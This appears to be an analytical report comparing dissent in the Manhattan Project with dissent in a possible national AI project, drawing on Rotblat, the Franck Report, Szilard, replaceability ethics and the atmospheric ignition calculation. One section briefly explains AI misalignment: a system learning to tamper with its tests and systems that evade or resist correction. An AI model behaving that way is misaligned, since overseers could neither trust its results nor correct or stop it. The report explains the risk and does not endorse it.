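# Where the comparison with bomb projects fails for dissent inside national AI projects

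## Dissent in the Manhattan Project and the idea of a national AI project

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program, joined by British scientists, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In a national AI project, a state would run, fund or direct an effort to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), either in its own laboratories or through companies. Since 2024, American officials and advisers have called for a project of this kind and borrowed the Manhattan Project's name for it.

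Many Manhattan Project scientists dreaded the bomb but worked on it because they thought Germany was building one too. Scientists in later weapons programs gave similar reasons for staying in their jobs and keeping quiet. The rival argument, as this report calls it, is that if our side does not build the weapon, the other side will, and that would be worse. This argument may not apply to researchers in a state-backed AI project, whose product and employers differ a good deal from those of the 1940s.

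Insider dissent is opposition by people who work on a project, and it takes four forms. An internal objection is made within the project, such as in a memo to the director or a petition sent through official channels. In a public statement, the person tells outsiders about the disagreement without revealing secrets. Resignation means leaving the project, with or without an explanation. Exposure means telling outsiders, without permission, about a secret project or a breach of an agreement.

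### Joining and leaving the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked out in February 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled trying to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction, but he kept worrying that German physicists might have fewer scruples. After Germany overran Poland that September, Rotblat, who was already in England, began experiments in Liverpool. He wanted a bomb so that nobody would use one, reasoning that if Hitler could get a bomb, only the threat of retaliation in kind would deter him from using it.

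Other scientists on the project reasoned in much the same way. In *The Franck Report*, seven members of the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago wrote that American scientists had pressed for a large military program mainly because of German work on the weapon (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945).

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, in early 1944. He saw how much effort the Americans needed even with their resources intact, and concluded almost at once that Germany could not be close to a bomb. Yet he stayed for most of the year because he could not rule out a German shortcut. The rival argument can evidently keep someone working on a project even when he thinks the rival is unlikely to succeed.

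In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes his shock at hearing this while thousands of Russians, then allies, were dying every day on the Eastern Front. He stayed on the project. According to a November 2005 note in The New York Review of Books, whose writer had corresponded with him, he decided to leave because of news from Alsos, an American intelligence operation that investigated the German bomb effort. Its members entered Strasbourg in late 1944 and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale project. Rotblat then asked for permission to leave.

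Security officers responded to Rotblat's decision to leave with a thick dossier alleging that he was a spy who planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could easily refute the details, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. According to the New York Review of Books note, officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues. He agreed to a cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland, and sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box containing his research notes and correspondence disappeared on the train to New York and was never found.

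Joseph Rotblat's is the one well-known resignation from Los Alamos on grounds of conscience, but almost nobody knew his reason at the time. The 2005 note identifies no other scientist who left for that reason. His resignation could not set an example for the colleagues who might have followed him, because they were told instead that he was leaving because of his family.

Rotblat asked why the other scientists had stayed on the project, and based his answer on conversations before his departure and long after it. The most common reason he found was curiosity about whether a test would confirm the calculations. Some thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. He judged that most had no moral qualms and were content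 to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

None of those reasons is the rival argument. If Rotblat's account is right, fear of a German bomb brought many people into the project, and other things kept them there after that fear had gone. But his account is one man's recollection after forty years, and because he had left, he might well have judged those who stayed harshly. A new fear may also have replaced the old one. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) dates the easing of the German fear to 1943 and says that many project scientists were coming to fear what the post-war world would be like. Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival.

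### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The better-known dissent came the following summer, after Germany had surrendered. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that Arthur Compton brought this news to the Chicago laboratory, where a committee formed under the physicist James Franck to study the question. The committee finished its report on 11 June.

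Much of the report is about an arms race. The committee argued that secrecy could protect the United States for at most a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts and Russian physicists could retrace the American steps. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe from a surprise attack on its cities either. The committee saw an international agreement as the only real protection, but lack of trust stood in the way. A sudden attack on Japan would destroy trust, since other nations would hardly believe a country that had secretly built such a weapon, used it without notice and then proposed to abolish it. The committee therefore recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations.

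The committee also argued that if an agreement was out of reach, the United States should hold back even a demonstration, because the first public proof that the bomb worked would start the race in earnest. Delay would let the country extend its lead, provided that support for further development continued. This argument against using or even showing the bomb assumes that Americans will go on making bombs. The committee accepted concern about rivals as a reason for having built the weapon, and used the same concern to argue against the plan to drop it.

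The report dissented only by objecting. It went to the government as a secret document, one of six copies, with a notice that the Espionage Act forbade revealing its contents to anyone unauthorized. Even so, a military censor inked out one full sentence and altered others.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried again in July with a petition to the President. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, recalls that scientists had feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which the only defense might be a counterattack by the same means, but says that "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". The petition asks the President not to use the bomb unless he has published the terms he would impose on Japan and the Japanese, knowing them, have refused to surrender. Even then, it asks him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved.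 It does not ask him to stop making bombs, and it grants that the country might be forced to use them under certain conditions.

Seventy people signed the 17 July version of the petition, including Szilard, Eugene Wigner and many junior chemists, research assistants and technicians. In the *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), which went to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with an earlier draft, Szilard pointed out that people everywhere condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis. He thought project scientists who kept silent would have far less excuse.

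The petition had no effect on the decision. Neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw it before the attack on Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to Szilard's *Szilard Petition*. Two later lists in the same government file sort signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against them. That is a reasonable guess, but the lists alone do not prove it.

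Two facts about this dissent matter for any comparison with AI: most of it came after the German threat had faded, and most of it was about using the bomb rather than building it. Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and the Franck Report and the petition both came after Germany's surrender.

A handful of scientists, among them Lise Meitner and Franco Rasetti, refused to join the Manhattan Project, according to a comment under *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 1944, Niels Bohr was talking to Rotblat about a coming arms race between East and West. By Rotblat's own account, some colleagues thought the work itself should stop but never said so officially, so the surviving documents probably understate how many people objected to making the bomb.

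Still, the pattern holds for the dissent that left a record, which limits what anyone can learn from that dissent. The Manhattan Project offers a fair amount of evidence about what scientists do once a feared rival has dropped out of the race, but much less about how they dissent while they believe the rival is still in it. A researcher in a national AI project would most likely be in the second, harder position.

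### What a national AI project could be

A national AI project could take at least three forms. A state could set up its own laboratory and move researchers into it, much as the Manhattan Project did at Los Alamos. It could merge the leading AI companies, or parts of them, into a single body under its control. Or it could keep the companies separate and direct them through contracts, priority access to supplies and conditions on what they build. A potential dissenter's working conditions would differ greatly among these forms. In a state laboratory, the government is the employer and can impose secrecy from the first day. In a company under state direction, a researcher may keep the same desk and manager, and the only change may be that the government is now the customer.

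The most explicit American proposal is of the last type, despite its name. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains. It added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a higher standard. All twelve members voted for the report.

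The measures it recommended are less dramatic than the label suggests. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give items that AI depends on a "DX" rating, the highest level in a federal system that moves government orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Neither measure would create a new Los Alamos or address the safety of what the companies would build.

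Chris Wright, the energy secretary, made the comparison on 28 February 2025 while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which dates from the original project. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports his call for a "Manhattan Project 2". WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* quotes him more fully as saying it was critical, as it had been the first time, "that the United States wins this race". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, stood beside him at the news conference. That same day, scientists from nine national laboratories tried out AI models at an event with OpenAI and Anthropic.

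As of December 2026, the United States has several programs and bodies that come close to being a national AI project, but none is clearly one. The largest is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), the mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Applying AI to science in this way differs from racing to build the most capable system. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

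The words "Super Intelligence" in that title don't indicate how capable a system is. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and federal agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "AI".

The administration presented an accord with the AI industry on the same day as the executive order. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). *Inside Trump's new AI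 playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a task force that has to reconcile bitterly divided factions in the Cabinet, though its name might suggest a crash program.

State ownership of AI companies has so far only been discussed. In June 2026 the President told reporters that a partnership with the companies "would be a beautiful thing". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) interpreted this as openness to partial government ownership. From the other side of politics, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argued in October that a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs.

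All this looks most like an early and loose version of state direction. The government coordinates, buys and bargains, while private companies still build the leading systems. The government could also be running a secret program, as it did for years with the Manhattan Project. On the public evidence, though, a national AI project in the full sense is still only a proposal, so questions about dissent inside it are hypothetical.

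### Misalignment and loss of control

The arguments in 1945 were about what people would do with the bomb. Some dangers of AI are of the same kind, usually called misuse, in which a criminal or a government does harm with a system that works exactly as its makers intended.

Misalignment is a different problem, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest, rather than writing in aims line by line, so a system may learn aims other than the intended ones. For instance, a system rewarded for making software pass its tests might learn to tamper with the tests. While such a system is weak, its developers can notice the fault and retrain it or switch it off.

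Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. A misaligned system leads to this only if it is also capable enough to evade or resist correction, or so deeply built into things people depend on that stopping it is no longer practical. How likely this is remains in dispute. Franck and Szilard could accept the making of the bomb and fight over its use, because a finished bomb in storage does nothing until someone decides to drop it. That line between making and using is much harder to draw if a misaligned system can do damage while its own developers are training and testing it.

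### What critics of the nuclear comparison have covered

Writers have questioned the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons for years, mostly without considering dissent. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay that appears to date from 2019, reject it on five counts. The Manhattan Project began with the basic physics already done, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. It had a sharply defined technical problem and a clear test of success. It could gather an unusual concentration of experts, many of them refugees from Europe, in one place under military secrecy. It had about $30 billion in today's money for one coordinated effort, and the Nazi threat motivated the work.

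Martin and Halina wrote that worries about AI did not reach the scale of the fear of Hitler, and they found it hard to see how such worries could. That claim is now dated, because the Commission and Wright have since spoken of AI with that kind of urgency, whether or not the facts justify it. Their point about experts has held up better. Martin and Halina observed that AI experts work in competing, profit-driven businesses, and that many advocates of AI would be aghast at a plan to take researchers from their jobs and sequester them in a remote government laboratory.

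The paper mentions dissent only when discussing the one similarity it accepts between the Manhattan Project and a national AI project, which is that technical specialists had little say over how the state used what they built. Its example is the Franck Report, which it summarizes as urging that the bomb not be used militarily. That overstates the report's position. The committee opposed an early, unannounced attack but left room for a later one if the United Nations and the American public approved. The paper does not address why so few scientists objected sooner, or whether AI researchers would have better grounds or better means for objecting.

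*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) is more recent and closer to policy. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy has prevailed over many competing analogies, and she picks out three neglected aspects of it: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. On command and control, she compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to release a model, to show how much depends on single individuals. Dissent among the people who work for those individuals is not one of her three themes.

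In *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, Posner writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists had deep concerns almost from the outset but felt powerless, and that AI developers are now raising alarms just as those scientists did. His claim about early concerns fits the record if he means private worry, since the written protests came only in 1945. But he does not consider that AI researchers' situation might differ in ways that weaken the case for silence.

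Dissent in a national AI project might differ from dissent in a bomb project for three reasons. First, a misaligned system endangers the side that builds it, even if no enemy ever acts. The closest parallel in the bomb's history is a passing fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Second, the staff would come largely from commercial laboratories, where people are used to arguing openly and changing employers, though a state can put pressure on the companies too. Third, an AI system, unlike a bomb, may act without anyone ordering it to.

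## What "if we don't, they will" claims

People who say "if we don't, they will" may be making any of three arguments, depending on whether "they" means an enemy state, the next applicant for a job or a less careful developer. Evidence against one may not weaken the others, so it helps to set out the premises of each.

### Three arguments

The rival argument concerns what a country should do:

- R1. If our side does not build the technology, the rival will.
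- R2. It would be worse for the rival to have it than for us to have it.
- R3. By building it, we will keep the rival from having it or offset the harm the rival could do with it.
- So our side should build it.

R1 is a prediction about what the rival would do if our side held back, which may differ from what the rival does while our side is racing. R3 covers two hopes. The first was Rotblat's, to offset a German bomb by threatening to retaliate, which only required the Allies to have their own bomb in time. The second is to keep a rival from ever getting the technology. That is much harder, and building the technology first may help the rival. Edward Teller, a physicist who pressed for the hydrogen bomb, recalled in an Academy of Achievement interview that the Soviets took only four years to catch up once American success had made it clear that all this was possible. He was defending the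 work at Los Alamos, but his remark counts against R3.

The rival argument also rests on the seldom-stated assumption that the two sides could not agree to hold back. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, disputed this in the case of the hydrogen bomb. Garwin and Gottfried (2005), in *Hans in War and Peace*, quote his view in 1954 that the United States should have explored an agreement with Russia first. They add that, to judge by the memoirs of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet authorities would never have considered one. So the assumption was probably true, but the Americans who relied on it had not checked. Bethe also had doubts about R2, because he thought that in a war fought with hydrogen bombs Americans would lose their liberties and human values along with many lives.

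The replacement argument concerns one worker:

- P1. If I refuse this job, someone else will take it.
- P2. That person will do the work as well and as soon as I would.
- P3. My refusal would have no other effects that matter.
- P4. Taking a job is wrong only if it makes things worse than refusing would.
- So it is not wrong for me to take the job.

This conclusion is weaker than that of the rival argument, since it permits the work without recommending it.

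The careful-developer argument concerns who builds first:

- C1. Someone will build the technology whatever we do.
- C2. A careful developer is much less likely than a careless one to cause a disaster with it.
- C3. We are more careful than the others who might build it first, and would stay that way in a race.
- C4. Our taking part makes it more likely that a careful developer comes first, and this outweighs any speeding up of the race.
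- So we should build it.

People at Los Alamos expressed a similar view. *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023) is the text of a speech J. Robert Oppenheimer gave to the laboratory's scientists on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director. Among the motives people had given for joining, he listed a feeling that "probably no place in the world" offered a better chance of a reasonable solution, or a smaller chance of disaster, than the United States. He was referring to how a country would handle the weapon, whereas C3 also covers technical care.

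The rival argument and the careful-developer argument are easy to confuse because both favor getting there first, but they rank developers differently. Someone moved only by the careful-developer argument should prefer a cautious foreign laboratory to a reckless domestic one, while someone moved by the rival argument would usually prefer the domestic one.

The rival argument and the replacement argument are also independent. An engineer may think that her country must build the system but that her own labor makes no difference, because a hundred others could do her job. Another may think that the country should not build it at all, but take the job because someone else would. The two arguments can also conflict. If a good replacement is available, an engineer does not help the rival by leaving, so she cannot claim both that the race depends on her and that her refusal would change nothing.

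Bethe's career shows that one person can accept the rival argument and reject the replacement argument. He spoke out against the hydrogen bomb in 1950, then joined the project hoping to prove the weapon impossible. In spring 1951, Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work. According to Garwin and Gottfried, Bethe and other opponents had to assume that the Russians would find it too, so they turned to building the bomb. In 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Bethe called on scientists in all countries to stop working on nuclear weapons, because individuals could still influence events "by withholding their skills".

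### Working, keeping silent and declining to expose

Even a sound "if we don't, they will" argument shows only that the country should build the technology. Individuals use it to justify working on the project, keeping silent about its dangers and declining to expose them, but each of these choices needs a further premise.

"If we don't, they will" justifies a researcher's working on a project only if her labor would help, and would help more there than elsewhere. For months Bethe did not believe his would. He feared Hitler as much as anyone, but he thought the bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, so he worked on radar until he saw Enrico Fermi's progress toward a chain reaction.

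The argument for staying silent has to assume that speaking would help the rival, or slow our side down, by more than the warning is worth. How plausible this is depends on who hears the warning, since a memo to the project's director gives a rival nothing. Some of Rotblat's colleagues planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test, and others only after the war. They also assumed there would be time to object between building the bomb and using it. The test was on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima.

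Someone who declines to expose a danger must think either that official channels are good enough or that breaching secrecy would do more harm than good. Niels Bohr seems to have thought something like this. Byers recounts that in 1944 Bohr, who was helping the bomb project, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing the technology with all nations, including the Soviet Union, as a basis for international control. Churchill angrily rejected the idea. Albert Einstein then suggested that he and Bohr inform leading scientists they knew in key countries, but Bohr replied that they should keep to the wartime security rules. Rotblat left the project but kept quiet about his reason.

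A reason to take part therefore does not by itself justify hiding danger from one's own government or public. The rival argument supports keeping secrets from the rival, but one's own government has to judge whether R2 and R3 are true, and to do so it needs any evidence researchers have that the technology endangers its builders. The same goes for a legislature, though wartime officials saw it otherwise. According to Byers, they set up the Interim Committee without the knowledge of Congress.

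Warning the public is harder to defend, because the rival learns whatever the public learns. But a warning can leave out the design. If a researcher announces that her laboratory cannot reliably control its newest system, a rival learns little about how to build one, although it may learn where her side is struggling. Whether silence is justified depends on the particular disclosure, so "if we don't, they will" is not enough to justify it.

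### Objections to the replacement argument

The replacement argument is partly right. If two applicants really are interchangeable, it is hard to see whom the first helps by refusing. The philosopher William MacAskill (2014) argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration.

People are rarely interchangeable, though, which is the problem with P1 and P2. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours initially treated replaceability as a key idea. On this view, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has saved fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours gave the idea less weight, partly because employers often leave a skilled job unfilled when they cannot find a suitable substitute. The organization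 also notes that the argument shows only that a person's impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and warns against using it to ignore a job's direct harm. Even when employers find a replacement, that person may start months later or do the work less well.

A defender of the argument can reply that the replacement may be just as able and less scrupulous. In that case, a refusal slows the project a little and makes it more dangerous. This is the careful-developer argument applied to a single job, and it depends on facts about the other applicants that a worker seldom knows.

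Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) discusses a scientist who is considering a job in chemical weapons research. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover takes this excuse seriously because he judges acts mainly by their consequences. He rejects the retort "what if everyone did that?" because "that", fully described, means accepting a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, so the scientist can again answer that someone else will do it. Leaving other people's behavior out of the description may also lead to terrible advice. For example, a state in a nuclear standoff might disarm alone and face annihilation.

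Glover challenges P3 instead by looking for side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the rival applicants might not have wanted to do. His refusal may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and it leaves him free to campaign against such work without seeming hypocritical. If he took the job intending to work slowly, he would have to deceive his employers constantly, and Glover doubts that people can confine such deceit to one part of their lives. Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people who do something affects how many others will do it. His examples are votes for a small party and a run on a currency, but refusals might spread in the same way. He writes that acts of moral independence help "to create a climate where social pressures are less". Such acts can do this only if people know about them, and Rotblat's colleagues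 did not know about his.

Some workers argue that their own part is tiny. Glover answers them with a story about 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet they all lose their lunch again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, and one engineer among thousands is in much the same position. The story does not cover cases where someone else would have taken the beans.

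Glover admits that side effects will not always settle the matter. He imagines a scientist with little standing, a large family and little chance of other work, and grants that taking the job might be better on balance. Some people would refuse even then. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line about letting the lie come into the world, but not through oneself. He suspects that it puts keeping one's own hands clean ahead of what happens to other people. Still, he can admire those who live by it, since good character sometimes leads to a wrong decision.

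John Forge's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) gives a reason to reject P4 outright. Under his "means principle", people who knowingly supply others with a way of doing harm act wrongly, unless there is a justification for that harm. He imagines a weapons researcher who protests that she hurts nobody because she only does experiments and calculations. The principle still applies to her, because weapons laboratories exist to produce weapons. Forge does not ask whether someone else would have done her work, but nothing in the principle makes that an excuse. His *The Morality of weapons research* treats the duty not to provide the means to harm as a professional duty of engineers, but not an absolute one. A review of his book *The Responsible Scientist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that he holds scientists responsible for outcomes they foresee, even if they did not intend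 them.

The exception for justified harm leaves room for the argument about rivals, and Forge accepts that an imminent invasion could justify weapons work. He worries that the resulting designs can outlive the emergency. Mikhail Kalashnikov invented his rifle in 1946 to protect his country, and sixty years later he told The Times that it distressed him to see such guns kill peaceful people. Forge proposes that scientists do weapons research only under immediate threat, and that they form a collective that licenses its designs to the state until the threat has passed. He concedes that this might be utopian. Such an arrangement would be at least as hard with AI, since anyone who holds a copy of a trained model can make another.

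Ordinary judgment seems to lie between Glover and Forge. *If not me, then who?* (2024) presents a model that predicts people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. If so, the replacement argument is weakest as an excuse for the senior researchers whom a project most needs.

### Telling a reason from a rationalization

People can make any of the three arguments sincerely, or use it afterwards to justify a choice they made for other reasons. The two cases can sound identical, but one way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would stop if the premise proved false.

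Rotblat passes this test, since he asked to leave when he learned that Germany had given up. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, wrote that the Germans practically abandoned their project as early as 1942, more than a year before he reached Los Alamos. His premise was already false when he arrived, but the test is about what he believed. A more serious doubt is that by 1944 his premise was only that Germany might find a shortcut, which almost nothing could have disproved, so without the intelligence from Europe he might have stayed to the end.

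By his own account, Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, failed to reconsider his work when his original reason for it ended. In BBC Horizon's *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981), he said that the German danger had started him off, but that when Germany was defeated "not the singlest thought came to my mind" about reconsidering. He called this immoral. He seems to have forgotten his reason rather than been dishonest about it, since it was sincere when he joined and he then became absorbed in the work.

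Oppenheimer's speech supports the same conclusion. He listed several motives, starting with fear that the enemy would get the weapon, and said he believed them all, but then said the real reason was "organic necessity", because a scientist "cannot stop such a thing". If he was right, no news about Germany could have made much difference. The project's managers did not plan to stop either. Byers quotes a March 1945 memo in which General Groves recorded agreeing with the undersecretary of war that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead.

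The other colleagues who stayed had various reasons. Once the fear of a German bomb proved unfounded, those who stayed for their careers plainly had no justification, but those who hoped to end the war with Japan still had a reason that didn't depend on Germany. In his National Security Archive interview, Rotblat said Japan's cruelty to prisoners of war also influenced some of them.

Teller is harder to classify. In the interview he named the Nazis as the rival he and his colleagues had feared, and then credited Los Alamos with getting ahead of the Soviet Union. That could well be sincere, since the Soviets did build a bomb. But if a new rival can always replace the old one, the premise never proves false and the test never applies. A researcher could guard against this by writing down, before she joins, which rival she fears and what news would make her leave, though she would also need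 a way to get that news.

Failing the test shows only that the stated reason was not what kept that person at work. The argument may still be sound, and someone else may hold it honestly.

The matching question for the replacement argument is whether the person would refuse if nobody else were willing to do the job. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested roughly this in experiments on whether people use "if I don't do it, someone else will" to justify selfish choices. An earlier version from 2017 reports that participants did not use the excuse where a social norm marked the selfish choice as immoral. Where there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could step in. The 2023 version concludes only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Danzer and Holzmann found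 that such excuses also change consumers' beliefs about how common selfish behavior is and how far others accept it.

These were choices in experiments, which differ greatly from work in a weapons laboratory. If the pattern carries over to national AI projects, the excuse should be most tempting there, because AI is a new field with no settled norm about what its members may build. Glover's scientist would then also have another reason to refuse openly, since visible refusals help create norms.

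### Where the AI differences apply

AI may differ from the bomb in three ways, which count against different premises. Own-side risk, the chance that a technology badly harms its builder without enemy action, weakens R2. But it can strengthen the careful-developer argument, because it matters more who builds first if carelessness could bring disaster on everyone. A researcher who fears misalignment may therefore reject the rival argument and join the project anyway.

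| Difference from the bomb | Premise in question | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system endangers the side that builds it | R2: it is worse for the rival to have it than for us to have it | Our own system could harm us about as badly, with no enemy involved |
| The staff come from commercial laboratories | P1 and P2: someone else will take the job, and will do it as well and as soon | Few people have the skills, and those who do can work elsewhere |
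| The product may act on its own | R3: by building it, we keep the rival from having it or offset the harm | A builder who cannot control the system cannot count on it to deter or restrain anyone |
| The product may act on its own | The premise behind some silence: objections can wait until someone decides to use it | The system may do damage before anyone makes that decision |

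## Danger to the side that builds

Own-side risk is danger to the builder that arises without any act by an enemy. It counts against R2, the premise that the technology would be worse in the rival's hands, only if it threatens the whole country with harm on roughly the scale of what the country fears from its rival. Two Los Alamos physicists died of radiation after accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946, but their deaths were no reason to prefer a Soviet bomb to an American one.

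Retaliation falls outside the definition because it requires an enemy who strikes back. So does misuse, because anyone who deliberately turns the technology on its builder counts as an enemy here, even a domestic criminal. Accidents can fall inside the definition. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Neither exploded, but an explosion would have involved no enemy. But such accidents come from how people carry and store a weapon, and people can make them rarer without changing what the weapon does.

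A misaligned AI system could harm its owner even if no part failed and nobody was careless. Weapons scientists have also faced dangers to their own side, and their record helps test the idea that such a danger would make people speak up.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer and a few other physicists met in Berkeley to discuss a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would set off deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled Teller coming into the office and asking what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction might spread around the world.

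Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction extremely unlikely. Meanwhile, Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on vacation by a lake in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's account.

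Compton later recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes the remark and points out that a secret German program could have caused the same disaster. Compton's view amounts to rejecting R2 if the danger was real. He was one of the project's senior managers, and he held this view when he had strong reason to fear a German bomb.

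It is unclear how much risk Compton would have accepted. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959, and by the usual account she reported a limit of three chances in a million. Horgan gives her figure as one in three million. Bethe said that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus notes that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is doubtful how much of the interview took place. The remark about the Nazis probably reflects what Compton thought, but the reported odds are poor evidence of the risk he would have accepted.

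### How a calculation settled it

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument in 1946 in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602. This was a year after Trinity, the first atomic test, so the report may not match exactly what the physicists knew on the day of the test. Bethe insisted that the matter was already clear by then.

The argument compares the energy G(T) that fusion adds each second per nitrogen nucleus at temperature T with the energy L(T) that escapes in the same time. The reaction can spread only if G is larger than L. The physicists called the ratio L/G the safety factor, and they needed to show that it stays above 1 at every temperature.

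G depends on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured, so the physicists assumed the worst. They supposed that two nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, about the most that a likely reaction could yield. They could calculate L from familiar physics. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and these leave the hot region because air is transparent to them.

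The losses always exceeded the gains, by a factor of thousands at lower temperatures. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 near 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. To sustain the reaction, it would also have had to heat a ball of air about 57 meters in radius to the far higher temperature.

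The report nevertheless ends by calling more work highly desirable, because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure how often such nuclei fuse, and found that they do so less often than the report had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the data. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

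A calculation could settle whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere because the danger had a single known mechanism and the main unknown had an upper limit. Physicists could also test parts of the argument safely, since an accelerator can fuse a few nitrogen nuclei without risking the catastrophe. The same physics explained why the sun burns and air does not. In an article from the 1940s, reprinted online as Bethe (2020), Bethe explained that the sun's interior stays hot because radiation has great difficulty escaping.

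Ord is less satisfied, because secrecy ruled out external review and the physicists wanted a bomb for their country, which left them open to motivated reasoning. He also cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 5 megatons, but the bomb produced three times that because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. He argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1 percent, and that Bravo makes it hard to believe that it was.

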